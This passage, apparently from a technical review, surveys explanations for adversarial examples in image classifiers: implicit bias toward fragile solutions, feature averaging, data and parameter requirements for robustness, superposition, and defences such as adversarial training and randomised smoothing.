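These results are consistent with the relabelling experiment, because Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label. A shortcut can correlate with the label without helping a network fill in missing patches. But the results narrow their explanation of transfer. If the data alone determined which fragile patterns a network learns, the training method should have mattered much less than it did in these tests.

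### Can people see the patterns?

People may be able to recognise some of the patterns in the perturbations. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) describes an experiment in which people guessed which labels a computer had given to adversarial images. They did much better than chance on most of the images. The paper suggests that people may otherwise miss such patterns because their eyesight isn't sharp enough or because the patterns are spread across the whole picture.

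Menn, Feng and Lee (2022), in *Searching for the Essence of Adversarial Perturbations*, made the patterns easier to see by averaging. For each of 200 ImageNet photographs from 20 classes, they computed ten perturbations for each of 270 networks, each from a slightly noisy copy of the photograph. Averaging these 2,700 perturbations removed much of the noise that differed between networks. They then reversed the sign of the average and increased its contrast. Twelve people, who saw only these images, named the class of the original photograph 80.7% of the time on average, compared with 5% for guessing.

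The averaged perturbations changed every colour value by 0.02, or about 5 levels out of 255, and lowered the average accuracy of four other networks from 81.8% to 13.2%. Random changes of the same size had almost no effect, and perturbations made with a single network lowered the average only to 63.3%.

People recognised a faint negative of the object already in the photograph. These perturbations work partly by weakening the visible evidence for the correct class, such as a car's outline and tyres, so some of what they change is familiar to people. But averaging perturbations across networks keeps what many networks share and discards what is particular to each one, so we can't use it to determine whether the noise-like remainder of a single network's perturbation is a predictive pattern or an accident of that network.

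## Does training choose brittle solutions when robust ones exist?

Fragile patterns in the data don't fully explain why a network relies on them. In the two-dimensional example of Ilyas and colleagues, both a robust classifier and a fragile one fit the data, and the training method determines which one results.

A network with more weights than training images can usually fit those images in many ways. Gradient descent reaches only some of these solutions, even though the loss is equally low for all of them. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. They have mostly studied it to explain why networks classify new images so well, but it also affects robustness.

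### Small weights and wide margins

Suppose a network N has two classes, labelled y = 1 and y = −1, and the sign of its output N(x) is its label. The margin of a training image is y·N(x), which is positive if the label is right. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2019) and later work established what happens if training continues after the network fits every training image. The weights θ grow without limit, but their direction approaches a solution of the problem

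minimise ‖θ‖² subject to y·N(x) ≥ 1 for every training image.

The result covers homogeneous networks, such as two-layer ReLU networks, in which multiplying all the weights by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. It also assumes gradient flow, meaning infinitely small training steps. The solution meets the first-order conditions for a minimum but may not be a minimum.

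Small weights make a linear classifier w·x more robust. An image with a margin of 1 is 1/‖w‖ from the boundary, so the smallest weights put the boundary as far as possible from the nearest training images. In networks with more layers, the margin divided by the size of the weights still gives a lower bound on the distance to the boundary, but the true distance may be much larger, so the solution with the smallest weights may not be the most robust one.

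Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, give an example in which the two goals conflict. With 10,000 dimensions, it looks like this. There are 10,000 training images, and image i has the value 100 in position i and 0 everywhere else. Half of the images are positive and half are negative. Two networks each have one ReLU unit per image, and the output is the sum of the positive units minus the sum of the negative ones:

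- In network A, unit i outputs ReLU(0.02xᵢ − 1).
- In network B, unit i outputs ReLU(0.01xᵢ).

Both networks output exactly 1 on every positive training image and −1 on every negative one. Network B has smaller weights, so it is the better solution to the minimisation problem. But raising the 5,000 values that belong to negative images by 0.04 each in a positive image, a change with an L2 length of only 2.83, flips network B's label. Each of its 5,000 negative units then outputs 0.0004, and together they lower the network's output by 2, from 1 to −1. In network A, the same change leaves the negative units far below their thresholds, so they output 0. No change with an L2 length below 50 can alter network A's label.

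Vardi and colleagues proved a similar result for every two-layer ReLU network that satisfies the first-order conditions, whatever its number of units. They assumed that the training images all have length √d, where d is the number of values per image, and are nearly at right angles to one another. If the m training images are fairly evenly divided between the classes, a single perturbation with a length of about √(d/m) changes the label of all of them. Yet a network that resists changes as large as a fixed fraction of √d also exists.

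The theorem covers only training images, and it requires fewer images than dimensions. Vardi and colleagues therefore ran experiments on random points with random labels, using up to 1,000 dimensions and as many as d^1.5 points in d dimensions (about 31,600 when d is 1,000). At least 92% of the points had margins almost equal to the smallest one, and a single short perturbation changed the network's labels for all of these. The size of the perturbation required was almost the same for networks with 100 to 8,000 units.

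### Fragile on new images too

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the proof to images outside the training set. In the paper's data, each class consists of several clusters, whose centres have length √d and are nearly at right angles to one another. If training reaches a low enough loss, the network labels almost all new images correctly, however many units it has. But a single perturbation of length about √(d/k), where k is the number of clusters, changes the label of almost every new image when it is added to images of one class and subtracted from images of the other.

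Robust solutions exist for the same data. Frei and colleagues constructed an accurate network with one unit per cluster that withstands any change of up to √d/8. For tight clusters, even copying the label of the nearest training image would withstand changes of order √d.

The perturbation depends only on the cluster centres and their labels, so it fools every two-layer network that training could produce on these data. This may be one reason perturbations transfer between networks trained on separate halves of a dataset.

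The theorem's conditions are demanding. For ten clusters with centres exactly at right angles and noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each value, one of the conditions holds only above about 51 million dimensions. If the standard deviation is 1/√d, where d is the number of dimensions, about 3,400 dimensions are enough for that condition.

### Feature averaging

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) worked out in *Feature Averaging* that gradient descent on data of this kind makes each hidden unit point towards the average of all the cluster centres in one class, instead of towards a single cluster.

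Suppose there are 100 clusters in 10,000 dimensions, with centres μ₁ to μ₁₀₀ of length 100, all at right angles. The first 50 are positive. Up to a constant factor, the averaging network computes

f(x) = ReLU(μ₁·x + … + μ₅₀·x) − ReLU(μ₅₁·x + … + μ₁₀₀·x).

At the centre of the first cluster, the first sum is 100² = 10,000 and the second is 0, so the label is correct. Moving the image by 1 against each of the 50 positive directions and by 1 along each of the 50 negative ones changes each term by 100. The first sum falls to 5,000 and the second rises to 5,000, so the output is zero. This move has a length of √100 = 10, and a slightly longer one in the same direction gives the wrong label.

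A network that treats the clusters separately could compute

g(x) = ReLU(μ₁·x − 5,000) + … + ReLU(μ₅₀·x − 5,000) − ReLU(μ₅₁·x − 5,000) − … − ReLU(μ₁₀₀·x − 5,000).

At the same image, only the first unit is active, and it outputs 5,000. The change of length 10 lowers this to 4,900 and leaves all the other units at zero. Bringing the output to zero takes a change of length at least 50. In general, the averaging network fails at a change of length √(d/k) and the separate one at √d/2, so the ratio of the two lengths grows as √k.

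The averaging network is fragile because an image belongs to only one cluster, while an attacker can use all of them. If the attacker subtracts a little of every positive cluster and adds a little of every negative one, the total length of the change is small, but the network sums all the effects. Near the image, the network behaves like a linear classifier, as Goodfellow and colleagues proposed.

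The averaged direction is also a useful, non-robust feature in the sense of Ilyas and colleagues, because it predicts the class but a small change reverses it. Each cluster direction is robust when used separately, so training has built a non-robust feature out of robust ones. A network can therefore contain non-robust features even when the robust features in the data were adequate.

Li and colleagues proved their result for a network with a fixed second layer, very small starting weights and a small learning rate. The proof also requires the number of dimensions to grow at least as fast as k¹⁰ and the number of training images at least as fast as k⁷, where k is the number of clusters. If the unstated constants were 1, ten clusters would require 10 billion dimensions and 10 million images. In simulations, however, averaging appeared with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and only 1,000 training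 images. It still appeared with 10,000 or 50,000 images, and when the cluster centres had different lengths or were not exactly at right angles, but it depended on small starting weights and a small learning rate.

### Finer labels

The averaging network can fit its labels without distinguishing clusters, because the labels give only the class. Li and colleagues therefore trained a network to predict the cluster, then added up its probabilities for all the clusters in each class. They proved that each unit in this network points towards one cluster and that the resulting two-class classifier withstands changes of up to a fixed fraction of √d.

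Finer labels alone don't guarantee robustness. Li and colleagues also constructed a network that names every cluster correctly but fails under perturbations of size about √(d/k), because each of its units responds to one cluster centre plus the sum of all the centres in that class. Gradient descent does not end at this network, so with finer labels its implicit bias favours the robust solution.

They tested the idea on photographs by dividing the ten CIFAR-10 classes into two groups of five. They trained one ResNet-18 to predict the group and another to predict the class, then combined the second network's ten scores into a two-group answer. Under PGD attacks of increasing size, the network trained on ten labels was more robust at distinguishing the groups. The same was true for classifying MNIST digits as odd or even, and for both L2 and L∞ perturbations.

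To look for averaging directly, they replaced the final layer of a ResNet-18 already trained on CIFAR-10 with a small two-layer network. When they trained this network on two labels, each covering a group of five classes, its units pointed about equally towards the average representations of all five classes in a group. When they trained it on ten labels, each set of units pointed mainly towards one class.

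Adversarial training had a similar but weaker effect on the artificial data. It partly separated the clusters and greatly improved robustness, though finer labels did slightly better.

These experiments support feature averaging as one cause of brittleness, but finer labels do not remove the problem. Tiny changes still fool ordinary CIFAR-10 networks, which learn ten labels, and ImageNet networks, which learn 1,000, including many breeds of dog. A class such as "cat" might contain many further clusters that a network averages together, but the experiments don't test this. Li and colleagues also measured robustness with PGD alone, not with a varied set of attacks such as AutoAttack.

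### A different activation can reverse the bias

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, changed the activation function and kept the two-class labels. For an image of length 1, their polynomial ReLU multiplies a unit's ordinary ReLU output by (cos θ)^(p−1), where θ is the angle between the image and the unit's weights. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary ReLU, and a larger p makes a unit respond much less to images that do not closely match its weights.

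This matters early in training. If the starting weights are tiny, the units first change direction while staying small, and only later grow. Consider a unit whose weights have a cosine of 0.8 with one positive cluster and 0.6 with another. During the early phase, each cluster pulls the unit towards itself with a strength proportional to cos^(p−1):

- With p = 1, both pull equally, so the unit turns towards the direction midway between them.
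- With p = 2, the pulls are in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6. The combined pull points exactly where the unit already points, so it doesn't turn.
- With p = 3, the ratio is 0.64 to 0.36, and the unit turns towards the nearer cluster.

For k clusters with centres of length 1, Min and Vidal showed that the averaging classifier fails at a distance of about 1/√k, or 0.32 for ten clusters, and the separate one at about 0.71. They conjectured that training reaches these two classifiers, and supported this with a partial proof and simulations. Li and colleagues later proved the ordinary ReLU case in their own setting, and *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (2026) credits Min and Vidal with a proof for the polynomial ReLU.

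Min and Vidal also experimented on real images, training two-layer networks to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. Larger values of p made the networks more robust and even slightly more accurate, although the units did not learn individual digits, which the theory suggests they would. Larger values of p also helped on Caltech256, a set of object photographs, when the network classified representations from a ResNet-152. These tests show that brittleness depends partly on the choice of activation, but they do not cover deep classifiers trained from scratch on photographs.

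Another open question is how long training takes to reach the solutions these theorems describe. Li and colleagues note that the remaining gap may shrink only as 1/log t, where t is the training time. Halving the gap would then require squaring the time, for example from a thousand steps to a million. The 2026 paper on convergence points out that even if the weights grow slowly, the decision boundary of a non-linear network could still move quickly to its best position.

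### Simplicity bias

Feature averaging is one form of a broader tendency called simplicity bias, in which networks learn simple rules before complicated ones. Shah and colleagues (2020) studied an extreme form in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They joined pairs of pictures so that a handwritten 0 always appeared with a car and a handwritten 1 with a truck. Either half was enough to predict the label, but the networks relied almost entirely on the digit. When the researchers shuffled the digits among the test images, accuracy fell to about chance, while shuffling the vehicles barely changed it.

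Simplicity bias can make a network fragile if the simplest rule uses a pattern that a small change can reverse. Suppose one value separates two classes with a single threshold but only a narrow gap. Another value separates them by wide gaps, but the classes alternate along it, so a classifier needs several thresholds. A network that uses only the first value will be accurate but easy to fool. Shah and colleagues found similar behaviour in artificial data with features of different complexity. Their pictures that join a digit to a photograph are a weaker guide to ordinary photographs, because the digit is both simple and robust. These pictures show that a network may ignore a useful feature, but they don't show that the feature it uses must be fragile.

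### Does robustness need more data?

The results on implicit bias concern cases where training misses a robust solution that the data would support. Other theorems cover cases where a robust solution exists but the learner lacks something needed to find it, such as enough data. Schmidt and colleagues (2018) proved in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* that robust learning can require many more examples than ordinary learning.

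Suppose each image has 10,000 values. In the average cat, each value is 1 or −1 in some fixed but unknown pattern, and the average dog has the opposite pattern. Every image also has noise with a standard deviation of 5 in each value. A linear classifier that uses a single cat picture as its weights can tell the classes apart. The score of a new cat averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,600, so it is almost always positive.

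But those weights contain the noise from the one training picture. Their absolute values add up to about 40,700, so changing every value of a new image by 0.25 can lower its score by about 10,200, which is more than the average score. Using the average of four training pictures as weights halves the noise, and the same attack lowers the score by only about 5,400. The classifier is then right more than 99.9% of the time even under attack.

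The number of pictures needed for robustness grows with the square of the noise. In d dimensions, the noise can grow as d^¼ while one picture remains enough for ordinary accuracy, so the number needed for robustness grows as √d. With 100 million values per picture instead of 10,000, the number would rise from four to about 400. Schmidt and colleagues proved that, apart from a logarithmic factor, no learning method can avoid this growth.

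The proof assumes that each class is a single cloud of normally distributed points. In a second model of the data, every value is 1 or −1, and linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust. But a classifier that first rounds each value to 1 or −1 doesn't need the extra examples, because rounding undoes any small change. The extra data requirement therefore depends on the type of classifier as well as on the data.

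Experiments partly support this account. Adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks resist attacks much better on their training images than on new ones, as one would expect if they had too few examples. Extra data, including synthetic images, can make them more robust. More data also helped on Gilmer and colleagues' concentric spheres. But simulations by Li and colleagues show that more data may not help if ordinary training keeps averaging the clusters.

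### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argue that networks may have too few parameters to fit their data smoothly. Suppose a network with p parameters fits n training images, each with d values and scaled to a length of about 1. Their theorem gives a lower bound on its Lipschitz constant L, which apart from constants and logarithmic factors is

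L ≥ √(nd/p).

The theorem has three main assumptions. First, the labels contain some randomness, and the network fits them more closely than it could without memorising that randomness. Second, the images come from a distribution with concentration of measure in d dimensions. Third, the network's parameters are not enormous, and small changes to them change its output only slightly.

A counting argument shows where the formula comes from:

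1. On concentrated data, a function with a small Lipschitz constant is almost constant, so it is unlikely to match random labels. For one fixed function, the probability of matching n of them is at most about e^(−nd/L²).
2. A network with p parameters can represent roughly e^p functions that differ noticeably.
3. For one of these functions to match the labels, p must be at least about nd/L². Rearranging gives the bound.

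CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each, so nd is about 154 million. A network with 50,000 parameters, one per image, would have a Lipschitz constant of at least √3,072, or about 55. With 11 million parameters, roughly the size of a ResNet-18, the bound falls to 3.7, and it reaches 1 only at 154 million. Fitting the labels smoothly may therefore take about d times as many parameters as fitting them at all.

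These figures are calculated as if photographs varied freely in all 3,072 dimensions. If photographs vary in only about 20, as the nearest-neighbour estimates for a single class suggested, nd falls to a million and a ResNet-18 has more than enough parameters. A large Lipschitz constant also means only that the function is steep somewhere, not necessarily near every photograph.

Having enough parameters does not guarantee robustness either. Frei and colleagues' theorem holds for networks of any width, so adding units does not stop gradient flow from reaching a fragile solution. Size does seem to help when networks are trained to be robust. In the curvature experiments described earlier, adversarial training made a WideResNet slightly more robust than the smaller ResNet-18, though the two also differ in design.

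### Robust classifiers that are hard to find

Even with enough data and parameters, training may fail to find a robust classifier if finding one takes too much computation. In *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018) proved that for a broad range of tasks, if a robust classifier exists and computing time is unlimited, relatively few examples are enough to identify it. They also constructed a task that a simple linear classifier can learn, but that no efficient method of a certain kind can learn robustly.

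The methods covered are statistical-query algorithms, which use only approximate averages over the data rather than individual examples. Many common learning methods can work this way, including versions of gradient descent.

A simpler puzzle shows how such a gap can arise. Suppose each image has 100 black or white pixels, and its label depends on whether the number of white pixels in a secret group is odd or even. One extra pixel is very slightly brighter in odd images than in even ones. A classifier can easily learn to use the extra pixel, but a tiny change to that pixel flips its answer. A rule based on the secret group would be robust, because a small change can't turn a black pixel white. But there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible groups, and for nearly all of them, averages over the images look the same whether the group is right or wrong. A learner that uses only these averages gets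 almost no information about which group is right.

The theorem proves that computation can be the obstacle for some tasks, but not that it is for photographs. People recognise objects despite small changes, so a robust rule for photographs seems to exist, but this doesn't show that gradient descent can find it in a reasonable time. Adversarial training offers more direct evidence, because it uses gradient descent and has produced CIFAR-10 networks with a robust accuracy above 70%. Present methods can therefore learn at least a large part of a robust rule for those images.

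## Does packing many features into few dimensions cause the brittleness?

Feature averaging makes a network brittle even when it has far more dimensions than clusters to tell apart. Another explanation is a shortage of dimensions. Photographs contain a vast number of patterns that could help a classifier, such as stripes, wheels and snouts, but an inner layer may have only a few hundred numbers to represent them. If the layer represents more patterns than it has numbers, the patterns must share those numbers, and an attacker may be able to change the layer's representation of one pattern by altering others.

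### Superposition and interference

In this line of research, a feature is a property of the input that a layer represents as a direction. Suppose M features have the values a₁ to a_M and the directions v₁ to v_M, each of length 1. The layer's representation is then

h = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M.

A space of d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. Superposition is the representation of more than d features, so that some directions overlap. If a later layer reads feature j by projecting h onto v_j, it gets

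v_j · h = a_j + (the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · v_j) over all other features i).

The sum is called interference. It does little harm if the features are sparse, meaning each is absent from most inputs, because then only a few terms are non-zero. A ReLU with a negative constant added to its input can remove what remains.

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed in *Toy Models of Superposition* that small networks learn to pack many features into few dimensions, and proposed a link to adversarial examples. A network given two dimensions for five features kept only the two most important when the features were usually present. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

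An attacker can make the interference terms add up. Suppose a layer represents 100 features in 20 dimensions, and the target feature's overlap with each of the others is about 0.2 in size, some positive and some negative. The next layer outputs the target feature's readout minus 0.5, or zero if that is negative. On an ordinary input, two other features might be active with a value of 1. They contribute at most 0.4, so the output is zero. Now the attacker changes each of the 99 other features by 0.05, raising those with a positive overlap and lowering those with a negative one. Each change adds only 0.01 to the readout, but together they add 0.99, so the target feature switches on although it is absent. The combined change has a length of 0.05 × √99, or about 0.5. A change of that length to the target feature alone would only just reach the threshold, and changing the other features by 0.05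 with random signs would typically shift the readout by 0.1.

In general, a change of length L can move the readout by at most L times √(1 + the sum of the squared overlaps). If the directions are spread evenly, the expression under the root equals M/d, the number of features per dimension. Superposition helps explain why a network responds to patterns that have little to do with the class, which the near-linearity account leaves open. On this account, those patterns are other useful features whose directions happen to overlap.

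However, the gain from one layer is modest: √5, or about 2.2, with five features per dimension. A tenfold gain would take 100 features per dimension. Gorton and Lewis, in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that the effect compounds, because features falsely activated in one layer can be used to attack the next. Eight layers with a gain of 2.2 each would give about 600, but like the product of AlexNet's layer bounds, this assumes that every layer stretches the same change by its maximum.

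### Tests in toy models

The toy model compresses a list x of feature values to h = Wx and tries to recover the list as ReLU(Wᵀh + b). It has no classes, so an attack's success is measured by how much it raises the reconstruction error. Elhage and colleagues allowed changes of up to 10% of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability more than tripled, closely following the number of features per dimension. Adversarial training reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks of 80% of the input's length. They were hesitant to say how much superposition contributes to adversarial examples in practice.

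Gorton and Lewis tested the link between superposition and vulnerability in both directions, using networks with 20 hidden units to represent 100 features. They first trained 30 networks on data of varying sparsity. Sparser data increases superposition, and the networks trained on it were generally more vulnerable. Vulnerability dipped when the networks arranged features in opposite pairs. In that arrangement, each feature interferes with only one other, and the ReLU removes negative interference. They then trained networks on an equal mix of ordinary and attacked inputs. At a given sparsity, these networks represented fewer features per dimension than ordinary networks did. In the two networks they compared in detail, the one trained on the mix had about half the average interference of the ordinary one.

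Changing the sparsity also changes the inputs on which vulnerability is measured. Adversarial training avoids this problem because the data stay the same, and it produced the same trend. But some of the robust networks resisted attacks better than expected from their number of features per dimension, so how the features are arranged seems to matter as well as how many there are.

Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, repeated the adversarial training in the same toy model and looked at which features the networks dropped. In one test he multiplied 30 features by 6 and the other 70 by 0.2, and labelled the small ones non-robust. The adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70. The design nearly guaranteed this, because by his formula the attacks had a length of about 1, several times the largest value a small feature could take, and ignoring a small feature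 adds almost nothing to the squared error. The result is therefore weak evidence about fragile patterns in photographs, which can be among the best predictors of the label.

### Indirect evidence from ResNet-18

Nobody knows the true list of features in a network trained on photographs, so researchers estimate it with a sparse autoencoder. This second network learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a large dictionary of directions, using only a few at a time. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders on ResNet-18 classifiers that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5. With the same number of active directions, the autoencoders rebuilt the more robust networks' activations more accurately. Gorton and Lewis take this as a sign of less superposition, since a layer that packs in more features should be harder to rebuild.

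An autoencoder's success at rebuilding a robust network's activations is uncertain evidence about whether the network's features overlap. If the activations vary mainly along a few directions, the autoencoder will rebuild them well either way. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) also object, in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, that the measure has untested confounds.

Attacked images also activated more of the autoencoder's directions. In the last stage of the network, the average number of active directions rose from 126 to 351 under PGD, but only to 128 under the fast gradient sign method. Interference would cause such a rise, but any image unlike the autoencoder's training images might also cause one.

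In *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025), Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders but got a different answer. They computed each direction's share of the total activation, then took the exponential of the shares' entropy as the effective number of features. Four equal shares count as 4 features, while shares of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% count as about 2.6. In toy models, this number correlated at 0.94 with values computed directly from the weights.

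If superposition were the main source of vulnerability, adversarial training should consistently reduce the number of features a network represents. But the number rose to as much as twice its original value in networks that distinguished two classes, and fell by up to 60% in networks that distinguished ten. Wider networks were more likely to gain features. In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the early layers lost up to half of their features, while the number in the deepest layers increased up to fourfold. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how hard the task is for the size of the network.

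The two sets of ResNet-18 results could both be right, since ImageNet's 1,000 classes are a much harder task for that network than CIFAR-10's ten. But a network that becomes more robust while gaining features is evidence against the view that robustness requires giving up superposition. The feature count depends on how well the autoencoder works, and Bereska and colleagues recommend using the count only for comparisons.

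### Deriving the attack from the overlaps

In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026) used the class features in a classifier's last layer. Each class's weights give its direction, so no autoencoder is needed to find it.

For their artificial task, the input lists evidence for k classes, and the correct label is the class with the most evidence in total. A linear network compresses the input to m numbers with a matrix E and then computes the logits using the class directions w₁ to w_k. Because a formula determines the correct label, the researchers could check that an altered input still belonged to its original class. The L2 perturbation that most raises class t over class s is proportional to

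Eᵀ(w_t − w_s).

In the trained networks, each class's evidence entered the representation along roughly the same direction used to compute its logit. The attack given by the formula therefore changes the evidence for any class c in proportion to w_c · (w_t − w_s). Suppose classes 1 and 2 have the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the attacker wants to turn 1 into 2. If class 3 has the direction (0.71, 0.71), its evidence stays the same. If its direction is (0.71, −0.71), the best attack lowers the evidence for class 3 by 1.41 for every 1 it subtracts from class 1 and adds to class 2. The largest change is then to a class unrelated to either label, which may be why perturbations look like noise.

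Attacks found by PGD closely matched the formula. The cosine similarity was 0.97 with six classes in two dimensions, 0.96 with 30 classes in ten dimensions and 0.92 with 90 classes in 30 dimensions, compared with zero for random directions. This is limited evidence that superposition causes the brittleness, because PGD follows gradients and the formula is the gradient of the difference between two logits in any linear network, with or without superposition. Square Attack, which uses no gradients, reached only 0.55 with 90 classes.

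The experiments that varied the amount of crowding are stronger evidence. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, the class directions were at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempts produced an adversarial example. With two dimensions, robust accuracy fell from 98.7% for two classes to 75.8% for four, 31.0% for six and 11.1% for eight. More classes also mean more possible wrong answers, but with five dimensions, robust accuracy was still 87.2% for ten classes. When the researchers forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes did not change the network's evidence for that class.

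Attacks transferred more often when two networks had arranged their classes in the same way. When the evidence for different classes appeared independently, networks with different starting weights arranged their classes differently, and only 5% of attacks transferred. When the evidence appeared in pairs of classes, 33% transferred. When neighbouring classes in a fixed cycle tended to appear together, the arrangements became nearly identical and 98% transferred. The overlaps depend only on the angles between directions, so rotating a network's whole representation doesn't change which attacks work on it.

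### Vision transformers with a bottleneck

Stevinson and colleagues then inserted a layer of m numbers before the last layer of vision transformers and trained them on photographs. For each successful attack, they compared the perturbation's effect on the other classes, as predicted from the overlaps between class directions, with its effect according to the pixel gradients. They excluded the original and new labels because including them would have inflated the correlation. The table gives their results for CIFAR-10, using PGD attacks within 2/255.

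| Bottleneck size m | Average overlap of class directions | Correlation between predicted and measured effects | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, common corruptions | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 50.2% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 66.5% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 74.8% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 77.2% | 13.8% |

With a small bottleneck, the overlaps predict an attack's side effects well. For example, a perturbation that changed the classification from "truck" to "car" also lowered the "horse" score and raised the "ship" score. Some of this is unavoidable, because ten logits computed from two numbers cannot move independently. ResNet-50 and a third architecture showed the same trend, and ResNet-50 stayed at least 94% accurate on CIFAR-10 at every bottleneck size, so a loss of accuracy doesn't explain the trend.

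The last column is harder to reconcile with superposition as the main cause. Widening the bottleneck cut the average overlap to a fifth, but accuracy under attack barely changed. Of the images a network had labelled correctly, about 20% were still labelled correctly under attack with the smallest bottleneck and 15% with the largest. Stevinson and colleagues cite the same figures to show that the vulnerability isn't just a loss of capacity, since accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose with ordinary accuracy while accuracy under attack did not. We can also infer from the figures that overlap in the last layer shapes these attacks without determining whether they succeed. Overlap in earlier layers could still matter, because the bottleneck doesn't change those layers.

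Most CIFAR-10 classifiers have no bottleneck and compute ten logits from hundreds of numbers. Stevinson and colleagues argue that these classifiers' representations may still use few dimensions in practice. When they raised the weight decay from 0.1 to 2.0, the number of dimensions that held 95% of the variance fell from 29 to 6, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. At a weight decay of 0.1, which they used in their other experiments, the overlaps predicted little.

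The account of transfer is also incomplete. Transformers trained only on CIFAR-10 arranged their classes similarly from run to run, with "cat" near "dog". When the researchers started from a transformer already trained on millions of ImageNet pictures, accuracy approached 100% and the order of the classes became random. Shared overlaps in the last layer could not explain transfer between networks whose classes are ordered randomly.

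### Primary cause or sufficient cause?

Gorton and Lewis conclude that superposition is at least one cause of adversarial examples, and possibly the main one. They argue that it can explain six known facts, including transfer, the noise-like look of perturbations and the lower accuracy of robust networks. They suggest that the perturbations in the relabelling experiment of Ilyas and colleagues contain interfering combinations of useful features, from which a new network can learn. Stevinson and colleagues claim more narrowly that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for vulnerability. They think an attack exploits whichever weakness needs the smallest change, and that superposition may be that weakness mainly in networks that are short of dimensions.

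As earlier sections showed, classifiers can be brittle without packing many features into few dimensions. A linear classifier on MNIST computes ten logits directly from 784 pixels, so nothing forces its features to overlap, yet small changes fool it. Feature averaging and boundary tilting also produce fragile classifiers when there are plenty of dimensions. Shi and colleagues accept that controlled examples link shared directions to vulnerability, but consider it unresolved how common the mechanism is in deep networks and whether vulnerability ever requires it.

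It is not yet clear whether large networks pack many features into few dimensions, which is called superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still describes superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Researchers often infer it from neurons that respond to several unrelated concepts, but such neurons can also appear when a network has enough dimensions for its features and the feature directions don't line up with individual neurons.

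The missing experiment would change the amount of superposition in a network trained on photographs while keeping its data, accuracy and capacity the same, and then measure its minimal perturbations. If the perturbations grew as the overlaps shrank, the size of the increase would show how much superposition contributes. If they stayed the same, superposition would be at most a minor cause in that network. Gorton and Lewis say they know of no way to make this change. Adding dimensions also adds capacity, and the network may fill the new dimensions with more features. Bereska and colleagues suggest using activation functions designed to discourage superposition. The bottleneck experiments come closest so far, but they change overlap in only one layer and also alter ordinary accuracy.

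## How far can the instability be reduced, and how do people compare?

Adversarial training remains the most successful way to make an image classifier more stable. On CIFAR-10, an ordinary network has a robust accuracy of 0% at a limit of 8/255, while the best adversarially trained networks exceed 70% but still fail on about a quarter of the test images.

### Training against the worst perturbation

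Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average loss after an attacker has done the most damage the budget ε allows. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write it as a minimum over weights of a maximum over perturbations:

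minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of loss(f_θ(x + δ), y) ].

In practice, training alternates between the two problems:

1. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on a batch of training images. Bartoldson and colleagues use ten steps of 2/255 each.
2. Hold the altered images fixed and adjust the weights to lower the loss on them.
3. Discard the perturbations, which were made for the old weights, and start again with a new batch.

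By their estimate, the ten-step attack makes each round of training nine times as expensive as an ordinary one.

A two-class linear classifier shows how this changes the weights. The worst perturbation lowers the correct class's lead by exactly ε times the sum of the absolute weights. In the earlier example of cats and dogs, one value averages 1 or −1, another averages 0.03 or −0.03, and the attacker can change each by 0.1. A unit of weight on the first value adds 1 to the average lead, while a unit on the second adds only 0.03. Either unit lets the attacker lower the lead by 0.1, which is more than the second adds. Training against the exact worst case therefore gives the second value no weight, although ordinary training gave it most of the weight.

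For a deep network nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly, so the network learns to resist only the perturbations that PGD finds.

Many recent networks are trained with TRADES, a variant of adversarial training that adds a penalty to the ordinary loss, weighted by β, for changing the output when the image is perturbed. A larger β is meant to increase robustness at the expense of ordinary accuracy, but beyond some point robustness stops improving. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), Wu, Song and colleagues raised β from 2 to 6 on a CIFAR-10 transformer. Ordinary accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy peaked at 71.3% with β = 3 and then fell to 70.7%.

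### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing, unlike adversarial training, comes with a proof of robustness. It builds a smoothed classifier that adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of an image, labels each copy with the original network, and returns the most common label.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that no perturbation with an L2 length below

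R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

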